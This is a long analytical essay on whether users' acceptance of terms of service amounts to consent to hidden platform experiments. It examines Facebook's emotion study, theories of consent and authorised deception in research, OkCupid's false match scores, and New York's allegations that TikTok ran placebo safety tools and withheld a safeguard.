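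Permission to use data does not include permission to change the feed. A patient who lets a hospital study her medical records has not agreed that her doctors may change her medication to see what happens to the records. Kramer and colleagues overlooked this difference when they wrote "as such." They had just explained that only software read the posts, which answers a worry about privacy. Facebook's first response to the press, that it had collected no unnecessary data and stored everything securely, also failed to address the changes to the feed.

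In Facebook's policy as it stood in October 2012, the wording that comes closest to covering the feed itself is in *Information we receive about you*, where Facebook explains that it may combine data about people "to determine which friends we should show you in your News Feed". Anyone who read this would know that Facebook selected posts, and would probably assume that it was trying to pick the friends they cared about. As EPIC notes, Facebook's help pages listed factors that affected the selection, including how many comments a post had, who wrote it, and whether it was a photo, a video or a status update. A user who had studied all this would have known that Facebook left some posts out, but would have been wrong about why some were missing from their feed during the week of the experiment.

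Some defenders argue that someone who accepts filtering has also accepted the filtering done for the experiment. The psychologist Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, recalled a version of this argument in an email that The Laboratorium reprints. She wrote that the authors had told her their university approved the study on the grounds that Facebook filters feeds all the time under the user agreement. But people usually allow something for a particular purpose. Newspaper readers who expect an editor to choose the stories don't expect the editor to take the good news out of their own copy to see whether they write gloomier letters.

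Benton quotes Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, who made a similar point when she said, "This isn't A/B testing." The experiment was technically an A/B test, but her complaint was that Facebook wanted to change people's moods as well as their behaviour. It is reasonable to think that permission for ordinary testing doesn't cover that.

### What research subjects have to be told

"Informed consent" is a technical term in a scientific journal. *PNAS* follows the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. The rule did not bind Facebook. Relias Media's *Special Report* explains that the company was private, received no federal research funds and was not seeking approval of a drug or medical device. But researchers who tell such a journal they had informed consent invite comparison with the rule's requirements.

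Chiong writes that the Common Rule requires researchers to tell subjects, among other things, the purposes of the research, its duration, its risks and benefits, and any compensation for harm. Puschmann and Bozdag quote a similar list from Grimmelmann, who adds a contact for questions and a way to opt out without losing anything the subject is otherwise entitled to.

The May 2012 clause satisfies almost none of this. Users could learn from it that Facebook might do "research", but not what the research was about, when it would take place or how it might affect them. The same part of the policy explains how to deactivate or delete an account, but people who avoid the experiment that way also lose the service. Facebook had not offered even this clause to the people in the experiment.

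A proper notice could have been short. Facebook might have written: "For one week in January we will leave some of your friends' happy posts out of your feed, to see whether your own posts become gloomier. You may feel a little worse, and you will get nothing for taking part. Write to this address with any questions, or click here to stay out of the study and use Facebook as normal." Like Schaer's team, Facebook risked spoiling its results by explaining the hypothesis, but that risk cannot show that users consented to something nobody told them about. (An ethics board can sometimes waive the requirement of consent, but Chiong notes that the researchers had not applied for a waiver.)

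### What fixes the scope of consent

Facebook's defenders could say that all this takes the wording too seriously. People often give each other permission in general terms, without listing everything they allow. Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* is about how far such permission extends. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of letting a friend stay in your summer house while you are away. May the friend bring a partner, or a dog?

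One answer is that it depends on what you intended. The friend may bring the dog only if you meant to release them from their duty not to. The argument is that consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and that this control is worth little if they can decide whether to consent but not what they consent to.

Dougherty's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* describes intentions as dividing possible interactions into two sets. A person can make this division without having thought of every interaction in each set, just as a diner can order a fixed menu without considering every dish on it. So a user could intend to permit whatever Facebook normally does to choose posts without knowing what that is.

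But many users did not know that Facebook chose which posts they saw. Yarkoni (2014) first defended the study by saying that most people realise companies constantly manipulate their experience online. After watching the reaction for two days, he wrote in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that he had clearly been wrong, and that a surprisingly large number of people had been unaware of it. Someone who believes that the feed contains everything their friends post cannot have intended to let Facebook hide some of it. Users who knew about the filter may have intended to permit it, but most presumably thought it selected interesting posts. Puschmann and Bozdag quote Mary DeRosa, who thought that some consumers would knowingly agree to research like this, but that probably none had.

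Philosophers who think consent requires an intention to permit something disagree about whether that intention is enough. Some hold that the other person must also understand what you mean to permit. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is a state of mind and needs no communication. The dispute makes little difference to the Facebook case, because if hardly any users intended to permit the experiment, hardly any consented to it on either view.

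Dougherty rejects the idea that the scope of consent depends on intention, because people can permit more than they meant to. Woodard's example is a host who says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. If the dog is a Labrador, the friend may still bring it, even if the host privately wanted no Labradors, because what the host publicly said outweighs what they had in mind. Platforms need something like this view because they want to hold users to what they clicked on, whatever the users were thinking.

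On Dougherty's own account, the scope of consent depends on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the principle that someone's consent covers an act if the available evidence gives enough support for thinking they intended it to, and would still do so after the person receiving the consent had made all the enquiries they ought to make. The evidence has to be of a kind that both sides must reasonably accept as relevant. It includes conventions and context as well as words, and how much is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. For example, if a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor should make sure that the patient really means to accept it.

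In January 2012 Facebook had no good reason to think that users meant to permit the experiment. They had clicked to accept the terms, but the policy didn't mention experiments, and Facebook's help pages gave other reasons for missing posts. Facebook could hardly have believed that most users had read the policy, and it could have surveyed them about what they thought it allowed. The clause added in May 2012 would have strengthened Facebook's case slightly, but a reader would still have taken it to be about data.

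Ichikawa thinks Dougherty's principle has an odd consequence. If the doctor investigates and learns that the patient did understand, then on Dougherty's view the consent now covers the biopsy although it did not before, even though the patient has done nothing new. Ichikawa would say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. This seems right, and it slightly changes the charge against Facebook. A few users may have meant to permit experiments of every kind, in which case Facebook had their consent. But it didn't know who they were, and it treated everyone else as if they had agreed too.

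Woodard has a more practical worry, that Dougherty's principle will not settle many disputes, because people who disagree about what someone consented to will often also disagree about how to read the evidence. Facebook and its critics, for example, disagreed about what "provide and enhance the services" conveys. But Facebook wrote the terms, decided how prominently to display them and was the only party that knew about the experiment, so it is fair to read unclear wording against Facebook.

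### The aftermath

No university ethics board had checked the claim about consent before the paper came out. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only the results, never the users' data. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that the rules did not require a review, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, while Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's part before the analysis as "initial discussions". If they helped design the experiment, it is hard to see how they were simply analyzing existing data.

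Cornell had also said at first that the work had outside funding, which could have brought it under the Common Rule if the money was federal. The Guardian's *Facebook Denies Emotion Contagion Study Had Government and Military Ties* reports that the university later called this a mistake and said Hancock and Guillory had neither requested nor received outside funding.

Fiske was concerned about the study's ethics, but she believed that Cornell's board had approved it, so she decided that the journal should not second-guess the board. But the board had only concluded that the study was outside its responsibility. Each party could assume that another had dealt with the question of consent, and the only answer anyone had given was the sentence about the Data Use Policy.

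In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), which alerted readers to a problem without withdrawing the paper. Verma stood by the decision to publish and accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he called it "a matter of concern" that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. He quoted the paper's sentence about consent without endorsing it.

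Kramer apologised in a Facebook post for the distress the study had caused, and wrote that in hindsight its benefits might not have justified all the anxiety. He put the number of people affected at about 0.04% of users, or one in 2,500. Vincent reports that Facebook had some 800 million users around that time, so this would be about 320,000 people. That is roughly the combined size of the two groups from whose feeds the software hid posts according to mood. It leaves out a similar number of people in the control groups, whose feeds lost posts at random, also without their knowledge.

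On 3 July 2014 EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It argued that Facebook had deceived users by not telling them that they might be subject to behavioural testing, and by sharing their data with university researchers when it had mentioned only friends, advertisers and developers. The complaint about testing is stronger, because Cornell maintains that Hancock never had access to user data. EPIC also accused Facebook of breaking a settlement with the FTC that barred it from misrepresenting who could see people's information, but that settlement became final in July 2012, six months after the experiment. Data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain also said they would look into the study.

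EPIC's complaint had little effect. By April 2019 the FTC had not taken any enforcement action against Facebook under their existing settlement, according to EPIC's *Challenge to FTC/Facebook 2019 Settlement*. That July, after a scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the agency announced a new $5 billion settlement. EPIC protested that the deal would wipe out more than 26,000 pending complaints, presumably including the one about the emotion experiment. A federal judge refused to let EPIC join the case and approved the deal in April 2020.

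The FTC addressed a closely related question in a 2016 letter to Facebook's lawyers, which EPIC later obtained through a lawsuit. The letter concerned a Facebook login product whose sign-in screen linked to Facebook's terms and its Data Use Policy. The FTC said that links to such "lengthy and general documents" were not enough to disclose a use of personal information that people would not expect.

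## Whether a person can agree in advance to be deceived or manipulated

If a user has read the clause about mood experiments, understood it and freely clicked "agree", the defence still depends on the third premise, that consent given in advance can cover influence that stays hidden. Some followers of Immanuel Kant think nobody can consent to being deceived, because deception works only on people who do not know about it.

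### The Kantian argument

Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly" agree to this treatment, so the borrower is using the lender merely as a means. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains why he wrote "cannot" and not just "would not". Suppose the lender knows the promise is false but hands over the money anyway, because she is happy for the borrower to have it. If she says so, she is making a gift. If she keeps quiet, she is only pretending to accept the promise. Either way, she has not accepted a false promise, because knowing that it is false changes the transaction.

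Korsgaard draws a general test from this. People can assent to what you are doing only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. They therefore cannot assent to an action that would no longer be the same action if they knew about it and could stop it. Robbery fails the test because you cannot rob people of what they freely give you, and lying fails because a lie deceives only those who don't recognise it. Korsgaard adds that a liar treats the other person's reason as a machine and works out which levers to pull. A company that tries out versions of a feed until one produces the behaviour it wants is doing something close to this.

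Onora O'Neill similarly argues in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), quoted at length in Kahn's *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* (2014), that genuine consent requires a real chance to refuse. A deceiver takes that chance away by revealing only the parts of a plan that make the whole look acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* illustrates her view with a repairer who lies about what is wrong with a customer's refrigerator. The customer can turn down the repair, but she can't refuse to be deceived because she doesn't know the repairer is lying.

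The argument seems to defeat the third premise outright when applied to platforms. If users knew at the time that cheerful posts were missing, the company would no longer be studying unsuspecting readers. Some influences would pass Korsgaard's test, since a skewed feed can make people gloomy even when they know it is skewed. But if an influence works just as well when users know about it, the company doesn't need to hide it and could ask for permission at the time.

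### Agreeing to a kind of treatment

The lender in Kant's example has only one chance to agree, at the moment of the deception. Someone who buys a ticket to a magic show agrees beforehand to be deceived, without knowing what the deceptions will be. During the show she knows that the magician is misleading her about a card, and the trick works anyway. A man who tells his wife that he would love a surprise party one day has given her permission to lie about her plans for some future Saturday. Patients in a placebo trial know they will get either the drug or a dummy pill, and they agree not to know which.

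In all these cases people know about the general practice, and the particular deception still works. Korsgaard discusses Kant's related test of whether you could announce a policy publicly without defeating its purpose. She applies it to lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for your friend. The policy passes because the murderer assumes you don't know he is a murderer. The magician's policy passes more easily, since posters outside the theatre already announce it. Korsgaard does not think this test settles the matter, because she holds that Kant's principle about using people condemns every lie, at least as an ideal. It is hard to believe that the principle condemns a card trick that people have paid to see. The false promise is different because the lender never agreed to a practice of unreliable promises.

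O'Neill's version leaves more room for advance consent. She holds that only someone's fundamental plan has to be open to other people's agreement, because nobody could get consent to every detail. She does not count the jokes and surprises of friendship as deceptions, though she thinks the same acts could be fraud or serious disrespect if they served a different plan. Kahn concedes that this may strike some readers as sophistry, since it becomes unclear when a deception counts as one. O'Neill's version does suggest a useful test for platforms: whether users knew the fundamental plan. They know it if they know that the company sometimes tries to shift people's moods in order to study them, even if they don't know which week it will happen, but not if they think the company is simply picking interesting posts.

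The surprise party also shows that people sometimes excuse a deception for reasons other than consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you also have to lie to your sister-in-law, because she can't keep a secret. She never agreed to be lied to, but the lie seems harmless to many people, perhaps because she too wants the party to be a surprise. A platform can't easily defend a mood experiment this way, because few users want to find out whether a company can make them gloomier.

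Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, reads Kant as requiring a person's actual consent to being used in a particular manner. She adds that whoever uses the person must, as a matter of principle, do so only on condition of that consent. Her example is a genocidal dictator who selects victims for dangerous medical experiments. One victim genuinely consents because he believes the benefits to humanity outweigh his own agony, but the dictator would have gone ahead regardless. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses every victim merely as a means except this one. A company that would run the same experiment whatever its users had agreed to raises a milder form of this problem. Facebook ran its emotion experiment four months before its policy mentioned research, so it can hardly have made the experiment conditional on users accepting that clause.

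The Kantian argument therefore leaves open the possibility of consenting in advance to hidden influence, but it does show that people must know what kind of influence they are agreeing to. The difficulty is deciding how precise the description must be, a problem that researchers who deceive their subjects have worked on for decades.

### Authorised deception

Davis, writing for PRIM&R, an American research ethics organisation, cites an estimate that about half of all psychological research involves deception. In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, Wendler (1996) proposed that researchers should tell people before they enrol that a study uses deception. He called this second-order consent. Unlike ordinary consent, which is about what will happen in the study, it is about the agreement itself. The subject accepts that some of what they have heard about the study is incomplete or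 false, and agrees to take part anyway.

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, developed the idea under the name of authorised deception. They were discussing experiments that separate the chemical effect of a drug from the effect of expecting it. Researchers tell half the subjects that they will get the drug and the other half that they will get a placebo, but some in each half get the opposite. Subjects who expect a placebo but get the drug show the chemical effect alone, and those who expect the drug but get a placebo show the effect of expectation alone. The researchers lie to both of these groups, whereas in an ordinary placebo trial they truthfully tell everyone that they might get either.

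Under authorised deception, researchers warn all participants in the consent form that they have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" because they could not get valid results otherwise. They add that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that they will explain everything at the end. They can withhold the details of what they misdescribed, including the purpose of the study. Miller and colleagues criticise an experiment with the stimulant dexamfetamine whose consent form said only that some information "may be inaccurate". The researchers knew they would lie to some of the subjects, so "may" was an understatement. Platforms also use "may" throughout their terms of service.

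Researchers have much less freedom to hide risks. The Belmont Report, as Davis quotes it, accepts incomplete disclosure only if the research needs it, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling subjects afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must never withhold a risk to get people to cooperate, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. This last rule would be demanding for a platform, which would have to answer honestly if a user asked whether it was experimenting on their feed. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deceiving people about research that researchers can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Brigham Young University's guidance to its own researchers, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, extends this ban to legal and financial consequences and anything else that could reasonably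 affect the decision to take part.

The facts that affect that decision vary from person to person. Davis imagines an experiment on bystanders in which an actor pretends to have been assaulted. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder from a real assault might have refused to take part. Wilson (2014) builds a test on this point in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*. A person gives counterfactual consent if they consent and are not ignorant of any fact that would have made them refuse. In his example, a colleague asks to put your photograph "on the website", and you agree, assuming they mean the department's. If they mean another site and you would have refused had you known, you have not given counterfactual consent. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* has a similar rule, which generally bars deception if the subject would have declined with full information.

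An ethics board usually has to guess what would deter people from taking part in an experiment. A platform with millions of users could instead describe the whole experiment to a random sample, ask whether they would take part, and then exclude them from it. If a third said no, the company would know that roughly a third of the people who had accepted vaguer wording had not agreed to the details that would have made them refuse.

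The last step is debriefing, in which researchers tell people what was done to them and why. According to BYU, it should cover the study's true purpose, anything the researchers withheld or misrepresented, and why they needed to. Subjects should be able to ask questions, and may get the chance to withdraw their data. Miller and colleagues insist that debriefing cannot make up for missing consent, just as paying compensation for negligence does not undo the violation of someone's rights. Debriefing matters for a different reason when people have authorised the deception, because they agreed to be misled only until the end of the study. If the researchers never tell them the truth, the subjects are like Kant's lender, who thought she was lending her money for a week but never got it back.

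The Common Rule applies a version of this idea to "benign behavioural interventions", which are brief, harmless activities for adults, such as playing an online game. It exempts some of these studies from most of its requirements. If such a study deceives people about its nature or purposes, it is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware of these or misled about them. Researchers who want to deceive people without warning them can ask an ethics review board to approve a change to the usual consent procedure. The Common Rule therefore lets people agree in advance to be deceived, but that agreement can replace fuller oversight only in low-risk studies.

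### Whether a warning spoils the experiment

Researchers often object that people who expect a deception will behave differently. *Deceiving subjects*, a trade press report, describes how some board members at the University of Utah wanted consent forms to include a standard sentence warning subjects that they weren't being told everything. Researchers there replied that the warning could bias the subjects.

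Miller and colleagues had few experiments to draw on in 2005, and most were already old. In 1974 Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had been warned beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception reported as much anxiety as the others, and their pulse and breathing rates were no different. But this warning was weaker than authorised deception requires, because it was about psychology in general and not the experiment they were about to join.

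Wiener and Erker (1986) tested an explicit warning about deception. They gave 68 psychology students transcripts from a real rape trial, then told some the jury's actual verdict and others a false one. Half the students had signed a form saying "you may be purposefully misinformed". The warning did not detectably change how the students attributed responsibility for the rape.

With 34 students in each half, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/34)) to have an 80% chance of being detected, which would put the average warned student above about three quarters of the unwarned ones. Miller and colleagues also point out that psychology students often know that psychologists deceive people, so even the unwarned ones may have been on their guard.

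Miller and colleagues found one clinical study with evidence on enrolment. In it, Boter and colleagues (2004) told patients that they were withholding details about the study's purpose, and this had no substantial effect on how many joined. Patients might react differently if they read on a form that the researchers would lie to them. If many refused, the researchers would have a practical problem, but they would also have learned that people do not want to be deceived. As Miller and colleagues say, this would cast doubt on deceiving them without a warning.

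Interviews with potential participants in an antidepressant trial suggest that whether people accept deception depends heavily on the details. According to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, most did not think deception was unacceptable in itself, and only one, a psychiatrist, objected to all deception in research. But they did not reach a consensus on any of the specific strategies the interviewers proposed.

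None of this shows that a warning would be harmless on a social network. Facebook's emotion experiment found changes of about one word in a thousand, so even slight wariness among users could distort the results. A platform can reduce that risk by leaving a long gap between the warning and the experiment. Someone who agrees in March to a week of changes at an unannounced time before the end of the year will probably not be scrutinising every post in October. By then they may also have forgotten that they agreed, which would weaken their consent even though it helps the experiment. Occasional reminders that the study is still running would help with this without revealing the week.

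Miller and colleagues suggest settling the question by warning a random half of the patients in a study and comparing them with the rest. But the other half would be deceived without having authorised it, which is what the warning is meant to prevent.

Wilson's main objection to relying on advance consent is that researchers cannot always get it. In one study, a researcher dropped papers in a shopping centre to see which strangers would stop to help, and could not have asked the passers-by first. This objection does not apply to platforms, because every user passes through a sign-up page and the company can contact them afterwards.

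### Agreeing to be manipulated

Deception gives people false beliefs. Manipulation can also work on the feelings, attention and willpower they need to decide whether to carry on. A woman in a placebo trial may be wrong about what is in the pill, but she can still notice that she feels ill and leave the trial. By contrast, when a company tests a user's feed to find out what keeps people on the platform longest, it is looking for whatever makes it hardest to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulation can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. If this happens to the user, the company can't treat their staying as a sign that they still consent.

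This does not make advance consent to manipulation impossible. Patients under general anaesthetic cannot withdraw their consent either, and the surgeon still has their permission. But they know roughly what the surgeon will do and how long it will take, and they can complain when they wake up. People also accept some manipulation in ordinary life. The encyclopedia treats playing on an audience's emotions in drama, and misdirection in games, as plausible cases of manipulation that isn't wrong at all. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that even a fully autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation, since romance may depend on it.

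In another example from the encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. If she had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took, he would be manipulating her with her permission and protecting a choice she made with a clear head. An experiment designed to keep her scrolling doesn't protect any choice of hers, so her permission for it would need stronger safeguards.

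The most important safeguard is a way for permission to end that doesn't depend on the judgement being manipulated. Permission could lapse after a fixed period unless the user renews it after hearing what the company did. Platform terms usually keep permission in force until the user closes the account, which a manipulative feed may discourage. An experiment that tries to influence that decision should need separate permission, which ends on a set date even if the experiment has made people want to stay.

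It also matters where the manipulation takes place. Miller and colleagues describe a pain experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome, who were told they would get drugs proven to reduce or increase their pain. Some of these were placebos. The women's regular clinic doctor carried out the procedure. Miller and colleagues object that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for a doctor in this position to avoid violating medical ethics, even with every other safeguard in place, and that another doctor could have carried it out. People who visit a laboratory at least know when they have left it, but a platform experiments on users through the same feed where they read news of their friends, so they have no separate, trustworthy place to go back to while the experiment is running.

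### Three clauses compared

Suppose three platforms each put one sentence about experiments on their sign-up page, and every user reads it, understands it and is free to refuse.

The first platform writes, "We may use information for research." Like Facebook's data policy, this covers analysing records but not changing the feed. A court might read the sentence more broadly, but second-order consent requires people to know that someone will withhold information from them, and they can't learn that from this sentence.

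The second writes: "We test different feeds." This is better because users now know the company experiments on what they see. It is enough for a test of whether people prefer the newest posts or the most popular ones, since most users could guess that purpose and few would object, but it isn't enough for a mood experiment. Wilson imagines someone who would join a study of cancer treatments but no other kind of research. If researchers falsely tell this person their study is about cancer, they do not respect the person's autonomy, even though the person knows they are taking part in research. Similarly, someone might welcome tests that make the feed more interesting but refuse tests that try to make them sad. The sentence also mentions no risks, and some people would want to know that an experiment might change their mood.

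The third writes: "We will sometimes hide posts to see how your mood changes, without saying when." A user who accepts this knows the method and the purpose, and knows that the company will conceal the timing. They are in much the same position as the patient in a placebo trial, and the Kantian argument gives no good reason to think they cannot consent. The sentence also passes O'Neill's test, because it reveals the fundamental plan.

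But it still falls short of authorised deception, because users aren't warned that they may feel worse, or promised an independent review or an explanation afterwards. "Sometimes" could mean one week or every winter for ten years, and someone with depression might accept the first but refuse the second. Users who become miserable can't know whether the experiment is the cause, so they can't sensibly decide whether to withdraw.

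The company could fix most of this with a notice like the one Facebook could have given before its emotion experiment, except that this notice would say only that the study will take place during one week in the next six months. It would also have to promise an independent review, an explanation when the study ends, and a way to leave the study at any time without losing the account. Adults who read and accepted the notice would have agreed in advance to hidden influence for a known purpose and a limited time. They would not have agreed to let the company tell them anything false, as the dating site OkCupid did when it showed some users made-up compatibility scores.

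## When users are told something false: OkCupid and TikTok

OkCupid, an American dating site, shows users a match percentage for each person they look at. The site calculates it from survey questions that both people have answered, such as whether they believe in God or would allow a gun in their home. In an experiment its co-founder made public in 2014, OkCupid showed some users a percentage it believed to be wrong.

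Facebook hid posts, but it did not tell anyone that their feed was complete. A general clause about testing might stretch to cover hidden posts, but it is harder to see how it could cover a specific statement that the company knows is false. New York's attorney general accuses TikTok of something worse, letting users believe they had switched on a safety tool that in fact did nothing.

### False match scores

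In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, OkCupid co-founder Rudder (2014) explained why the company had done it. Pairs with a high match percentage were more likely to answer each other's messages, talk for longer and swap contact details. But users could see the percentage, so perhaps they got on only because OkCupid had told them they would.

OkCupid told pairs of users with a 30% match that they were a 90% match. Users who saw the higher number sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange at least four messages, the site's internal standard for a real conversation. OkCupid then told well-matched pairs that they were a bad match. Pairs who matched well and were told so had the best odds of a conversation, but Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". When the experiment ended, OkCupid told the users their correct percentages.

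Four messages are weak evidence that two people like each other. A reader named Jennifer commented on the post that the test may only have measured how much users trusted the site. She had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her, hoping things would improve because the site had scored them as matches above 90%. If she is right, the experiment relied on users' trust in the score and also eroded it.

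Rudder's post described two other experiments. OkCupid had once removed every photo from the site for seven hours, and it had hidden the text of some profiles half the time to see whether ratings changed. Another reader, Brandon, accepted both as A/B tests but said of the false scores, "You're just lying to people." His distinction is roughly right, but hiding the text was more misleading than he suggests. Users could see that the whole site had lost its photos, but someone who came across a blank profile would probably assume that its owner hadn't bothered to write anything.

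### Rudder's defence

Rudder defended the experiment in an interview for the WNYC Studios podcast *An Imperfect Match*. His best argument was that the false scores were only an extreme case of something OkCupid did all the time. Whenever it changed how much weight a question got, it had to test the new formula against the old one, and the same pair could then get two different percentages.

In an ordinary test of this kind, though, both numbers are honest estimates, whereas no formula produced the 90%. Rudder replied that random scores might have turned out better than the real ones, so users in the test might have been better off. This is hard to reconcile with his own post, where he wrote that the percentage was "very good at predicting relationships" by all of OkCupid's internal measures. Even if the formula had been worthless as a predictor, the 90% would still have been false, because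 users took it as a summary of how well their answers agreed.

Rudder also said checking the formula upheld users' trust, since some four million people a month relied on it. That is a good reason to run a test, but not necessarily this one. He asked the hosts how else they would do it. PJ Vogt said he wouldn't, and Alex Goldman suggested emailing 500 users to say that OkCupid wanted to run an experiment on their results and would explain it afterwards, which is close to authorised deception. Rudder asked what was "informed" about that, but the users would have known that some of their results might not be genuine, and they could have said no.

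OkCupid could also have hidden the percentage from some pairs. If well-matched pairs still talked more than badly matched ones without seeing a score, the formula worked. This test would have answered Rudder's main question, "does this thing even work?", though it would not have shown how badly matched pairs behave when told they are a 90% match.

Rudder thought the worst outcome for the 500 or so people who had sent messages was a stale conversation. Goldman raised one of the site's survey questions, whether anyone is ever obliged to have sex, and worried that a false 90% match could hide a dangerous disagreement. Rudder said this was one question among thousands, and that OkCupid made no claim about anyone's safety. He also didn't address the reverse test, in which the people who lost out were those who never sent a message. One reader wrote that she had turned down lots of men because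 she believed the percentages. She couldn't tell whether the experiment had affected her, and a corrected score is not much use once the other person has met someone else.

Rudder's post had opened with the broader defence that everyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. Dalton (2014), in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, also stressed how common such testing is, while reporting that many users felt the site had treated them like lab rats. But users haven't accepted a practice if most of them have never heard of it. OkCupid had neither informed consent nor the approval of an ethics review board. University researchers doing similar work would typically need both, as Grimmelmann notes in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*.

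Rudder predicted that within 20 years people would be as skeptical of such results as they are of advertising. That skepticism would hurt OkCupid too. As a reader called Mark commented on Rudder's post, the site wants people to trust the match percentage, "so don't lie to them about it".

### The tool that allegedly did nothing

Unlike OkCupid's users, TikTok's users had asked for a change. TikTok offered a tool called "Algo Refresh" to people who wanted to reset their recommendations, for instance to get away from videos that upset them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and filed a new version of her complaint under seal in August 2026. A judge later ordered the new claims unsealed, and Novak Jones (2026) reported them on 7 October in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*.

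New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave nonworking versions of tools such as Algo Refresh to thousands of users who had tried to turn them on, including teenagers and children. These users believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who had the working version to see how the tools affected time spent on the site and advertising revenue.

According to the complaint, a product manager responsible for digital well-being had objected to the test in an internal chat. The manager thought users might find it misleading, and wrote that the tool was meant to give people transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". New York also claims that TikTok oversold the working version by telling users it would reset the algorithm when the change was only temporary.

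### The safeguard that 15 million people did not get

TikTok's other test involved a change to its algorithm, made in 2021 to break up runs of similar videos that could be harmful in bulk, such as videos about sadness or extreme dieting. The company kept about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, on the old version. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, calls this a "backtest", a comparison between users who have a change and users who don't, and writes that it ran for up to a year.

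Most of what is known comes from an internal review that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023. It remains under court seal, but Bloomberg obtained it and published its contents in August 2026. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, quotes the review's explanation that the decision was "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on the number of daily users and other core metrics.

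The review concerned a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok's software had randomly placed his account in the control group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. TikTok's staff found that 73% of the videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10% broke the rules. They confirmed that the safeguard had not applied to him "by design". None of this can show what led to his death or whether the safeguard would have made a difference.

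TikTok has admitted part of this. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports a court filing in which the company confirmed that its tests may leave some of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that such tests make the platform less safe for those users. This admission is consistent with the claim that TikTok withheld a safeguard from some users. TikTok did not mention people who had switched on a tool and received a fake, and it has broadly denied New York's allegations. Publicly, it has said only that, "like most companies", it regularly tests new products and features. The evidence for the withheld safeguard is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the fake tool, which so far rests on New York's account of TikTok's internal records.

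Part of the dispute over safety is about what to compare these users' feeds with. James says TikTok gave them "an experience that TikTok has made less safe by design". If the safeguard worked, their feeds were less safe than everyone else's, but they may have been no less safe than before. That depends on whether TikTok withheld the safeguard from people who had never had it or removed it from some who had. Stanciuc writes that the company kept users on the old version, while Carville writes that it switched the safeguard off. The boy's account entered the control group in January 2022, after the safeguard was introduced, so Stanciuc and Carville may each be right about different users.

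In May 2025, a judge largely refused to dismiss New York's case against TikTok, although she struck out allegations about a children's privacy law and about TikTok's relationship with the Chinese government, according to Mealey's *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (2025). In April 2026, a Manhattan appeals court was considering whether the state had the right to sue on behalf of its young residents, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s TikTok Case Could Ripple to Other States* (2026). In October the case was still pending and separate from the large group of similar lawsuits that courts have combined.

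No court has ruled on the new allegations, and perhaps none will. TikTok settled a similar case with Alabama in September 2026. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). A settlement with New York would end the case without establishing whether the fake tool existed.

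### Specific assurances and general clauses

Suppose TikTok's terms say that the company may test features and that users may see different versions. If New York's factual claims are true, did the users who were given the fake Algo Refresh permit it?

If you tell a lodger to help himself to anything in the fridge, and later put a note on a cake that says "Not for eating, it's for Sunday", he can't eat the cake and cite your earlier permission. That permission still covers the milk, but the note is newer and specifically about the cake. Accepting the terms of service is also a general permission, often given years ago, and a user who switches on a tool has given a newer and more specific instruction, as you did with the note. On Dougherty's account, consent extends as far as the evidence of what someone meant to permit, and it would be strange to give accepting the terms more weight than switching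 on the tool. Llewellyn put a similar limit on blanket assent, which never let unread terms undercut the points the two sides had actually discussed.

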